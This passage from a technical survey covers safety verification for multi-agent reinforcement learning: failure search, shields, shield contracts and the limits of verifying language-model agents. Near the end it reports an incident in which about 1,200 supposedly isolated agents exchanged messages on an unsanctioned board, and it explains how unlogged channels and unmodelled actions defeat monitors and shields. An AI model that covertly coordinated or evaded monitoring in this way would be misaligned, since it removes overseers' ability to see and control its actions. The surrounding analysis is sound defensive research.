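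DisQ worked best on a task in which one agent tells another which landmark to go to. With separately trained networks, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes (5%), while DisQ with the genetic algorithm found 1,008 in 4,444 (about 23%). DisQ did not help when three agents with a shared network had to cover three landmarks. With random starts, it found failures in 3.4% of episodes, compared with 5% for random testing. It also made no practical difference in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies.

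One reason is that agents can agree on a wrong estimate. If two G cars each expect the other to wait, both predict a successful crossing. Their estimates match, so DisQ would discard a start that leads to a crash. In the zombie game with a shared network, the agents' estimates showed no large difference at any step in 85% of failures.

Low reward is also a poor substitute for a safety requirement. When two separately trained agents had to cover landmarks, 47.6% of the failures included a collision, compared with 21.7% of the other episodes. But failures made up only 5% of all episodes, so about nine in ten episodes with a collision did not count as failures. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their low-reward criterion cannot isolate coordination failures, and note that a tester could check directly for unsafe events instead.

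Even with the right criterion, a search that finds no failures does not rule out failures from starts it did not try. Suppose a team crashes from one start in 10,000. A thousand random tests would miss every such start about 90% of the time. If all of them pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This bound does not apply if a search method chose the tests, because they are then not a random sample.

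### Shields as safety games

A shield checks the agents' actions before they take effect, so it can be built without predicting what the networks will do. The amount of computation needed to build it depends on the model of the environment and the number of agents, but not on the size of their networks.

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one shield for a whole team by solving a *safety game* between the team and its environment:

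1. Build a coarse model of the environment and combine it with a monitor for the safety requirement.
2. Find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the team can avoid violating the requirement forever, whatever the environment does. The backwards algorithm for □ computes it, with every learned agent in the coalition and the environment moving first at each step.
3. While the agents run, let a joint action through if it keeps the game in the winning region. Otherwise, replace it with one that does, changing as few agents' actions as possible.
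4. Penalise the agents whose actions the shield changed, so that they learn to avoid such actions.

At the crossing, the winning region contains every state except the collision. The shield allows three of the four joint actions and changes (Go, Go) to (Go, Wait) or (Wait, Go). Two G cars, which would otherwise crash, now cross one after the other. Two W cars still wait forever, because the shield enforces only safety.

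The computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. The shield also has to receive every agent's choice before any of them takes effect, which may not be possible with cars from different manufacturers.

### Why separate shields need an agreement

Suppose each car has its own shield, which observes only that car's choice. As with the lenient and strict checks of single cars, two lenient shields would allow a collision, and two strict ones would keep both cars waiting. The shields therefore need coordinated rules. For example, B's shield could block Go until A is across, while A's shield allows every choice. B's shield must also detect when A is across. If fog hides A and nothing else reveals its position, B's shield has to keep blocking.

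*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows a drawback of leaving such matters open. In its example, a shield rejects one agent's move because a second agent might not get into the area that another shield controls.

Adalat and colleagues write down the division of duties as contracts. In one of their test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. Without a contract, the other agents might leave their plates, so the runner's shield keeps it away from the doors. If a contract requires them to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the shield can let it through.

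In three of the six environments, no set of separate shields could enforce the chosen requirement without a contract. In the other three, contracts raised the team's reward close to that of a centrally controlled team with a central shield.

Before training, the method searches a limited list of possible contracts and keeps those it can certify. In the largest instances, it considered up to 12,001 contracts and certified up to 390. During training, it tries different certified contracts and increasingly uses those that bring the most reward. It switches only between episodes, because if A switched to "A goes first" mid-episode while B still followed "B goes first", both shields would allow Go.

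Other recent work covers different kinds of agents:

- *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies agents that see only part of the state, and reports no collisions for its best combinations of policy and shield.
- *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield for one agent against a worst-case adversary. The agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the adversary.

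Marzari and colleagues caution that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete environments.

### Agents built on language models

A *language-model agent* uses a large language model to decide what to do. The model reads a text containing its instructions, messages from other agents and the results of earlier actions. It acts by writing *tool calls*, which are requests for another program to do something, such as send a message or run code.

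Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of a text against each other. If two parts have scores that differ by d, the softmax function gives the higher-scoring one the weight

1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The attention weight follows a smooth curve, so a finite number of linear pieces can only approximate it. Attention then multiplies this weight by numbers that also depend on the text, and a product of two variables is not linear either. The exact encoding used for ReLU networks therefore does not work for attention.

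Marzari and colleagues point out that variable history length is another obstacle. A recurrent policy compresses its past into a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer works from the history itself, which usually grows with every step. An inductive invariant for a transformer would have to cover histories of every length up to the model's limit. In their table of verification methods, the only one listed for transformers checks the robustness of single decisions, and they mark it as not ready for use on trained policies.

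It is still possible to prove something about the system around the language model. Suppose language models drive the two cars, and a car needs a permit from a small program before it may go. The program gives out one permit at a time. There are then three things one could verify:

| What one verifies | What a proof would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol | Cars that follow the permit rules never collide | Whether the language models follow the rules |
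| The permitted tool calls | Nothing a model writes can make a car go without a permit | Whether the models ever ask for one |
| An estimated model of behaviour | How likely a safe crossing is if the agents behave as they did in recorded runs | Rare behaviour, new instructions and new versions of the model |

Checking the permitted tool calls amounts to verifying a shield. The contract algorithm of Adalat and colleagues needs no description of the policies, so in principle it could certify duties for language-model agents too. The environment is difficult to model, however. An action like "go" has a few known effects, but a tool call that runs arbitrary code can do almost anything, so no small finite model covers its effects.

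An estimated model needs no such filter, but it can treat rare behaviour as impossible. Suppose an agent never went without a permit in 1,000 recorded visits to the crossing. A model built from these counts gives that action probability 0, although the true probability could be as high as 0.3%. He and Parker's interval method would not directly help, because it requires a lower limit above 0 for every possible transition.

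A game can also treat the language model as a player that may make any permitted call. Because this assumes the worst case, a safety proof still holds after the model is updated, but progress is harder to prove.

### When the model omits an observation or an action

All these proofs depend on a correct list of what the agents can see and do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. A game model based on that isolation would have been wrong about what each agent observed.

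Some results still hold despite such a mistake. With deterministic strategies, a coalition guarantee ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ already covers opponents who coordinate, so secret messages between them do not affect it, as long as the model includes all their actions.

A proof that a group *cannot* do something because its members see too little may fail if the members can communicate. For example, two cars without memory in fog cannot both get across using deterministic strategies, but they can if they have a radio. Overlooking such a channel would also undermine a safety case that relied on two agents being unable to coordinate. Results about Nash equilibria may fail too, since agents that can talk to each other may deviate together.

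A guarantee against every opponent covers only opponents limited to the actions in the model, so it can fail if the model leaves out an action. For example, if B can also reverse, a strategy that is safe against Go and Wait may no longer be safe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes shields for single agents and requires them to work only in environments that match the model. If the environment does something the model rules out, the safety game counts the resulting state as a win for the agent, and the shield's guarantee no longer applies.

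A monitor can compare each real step with the model and raise an alarm when they differ. The alarm may come too late to prevent an accident, and it can't respond to anything the monitor doesn't record, such as messages the agents send over an unlogged channel.
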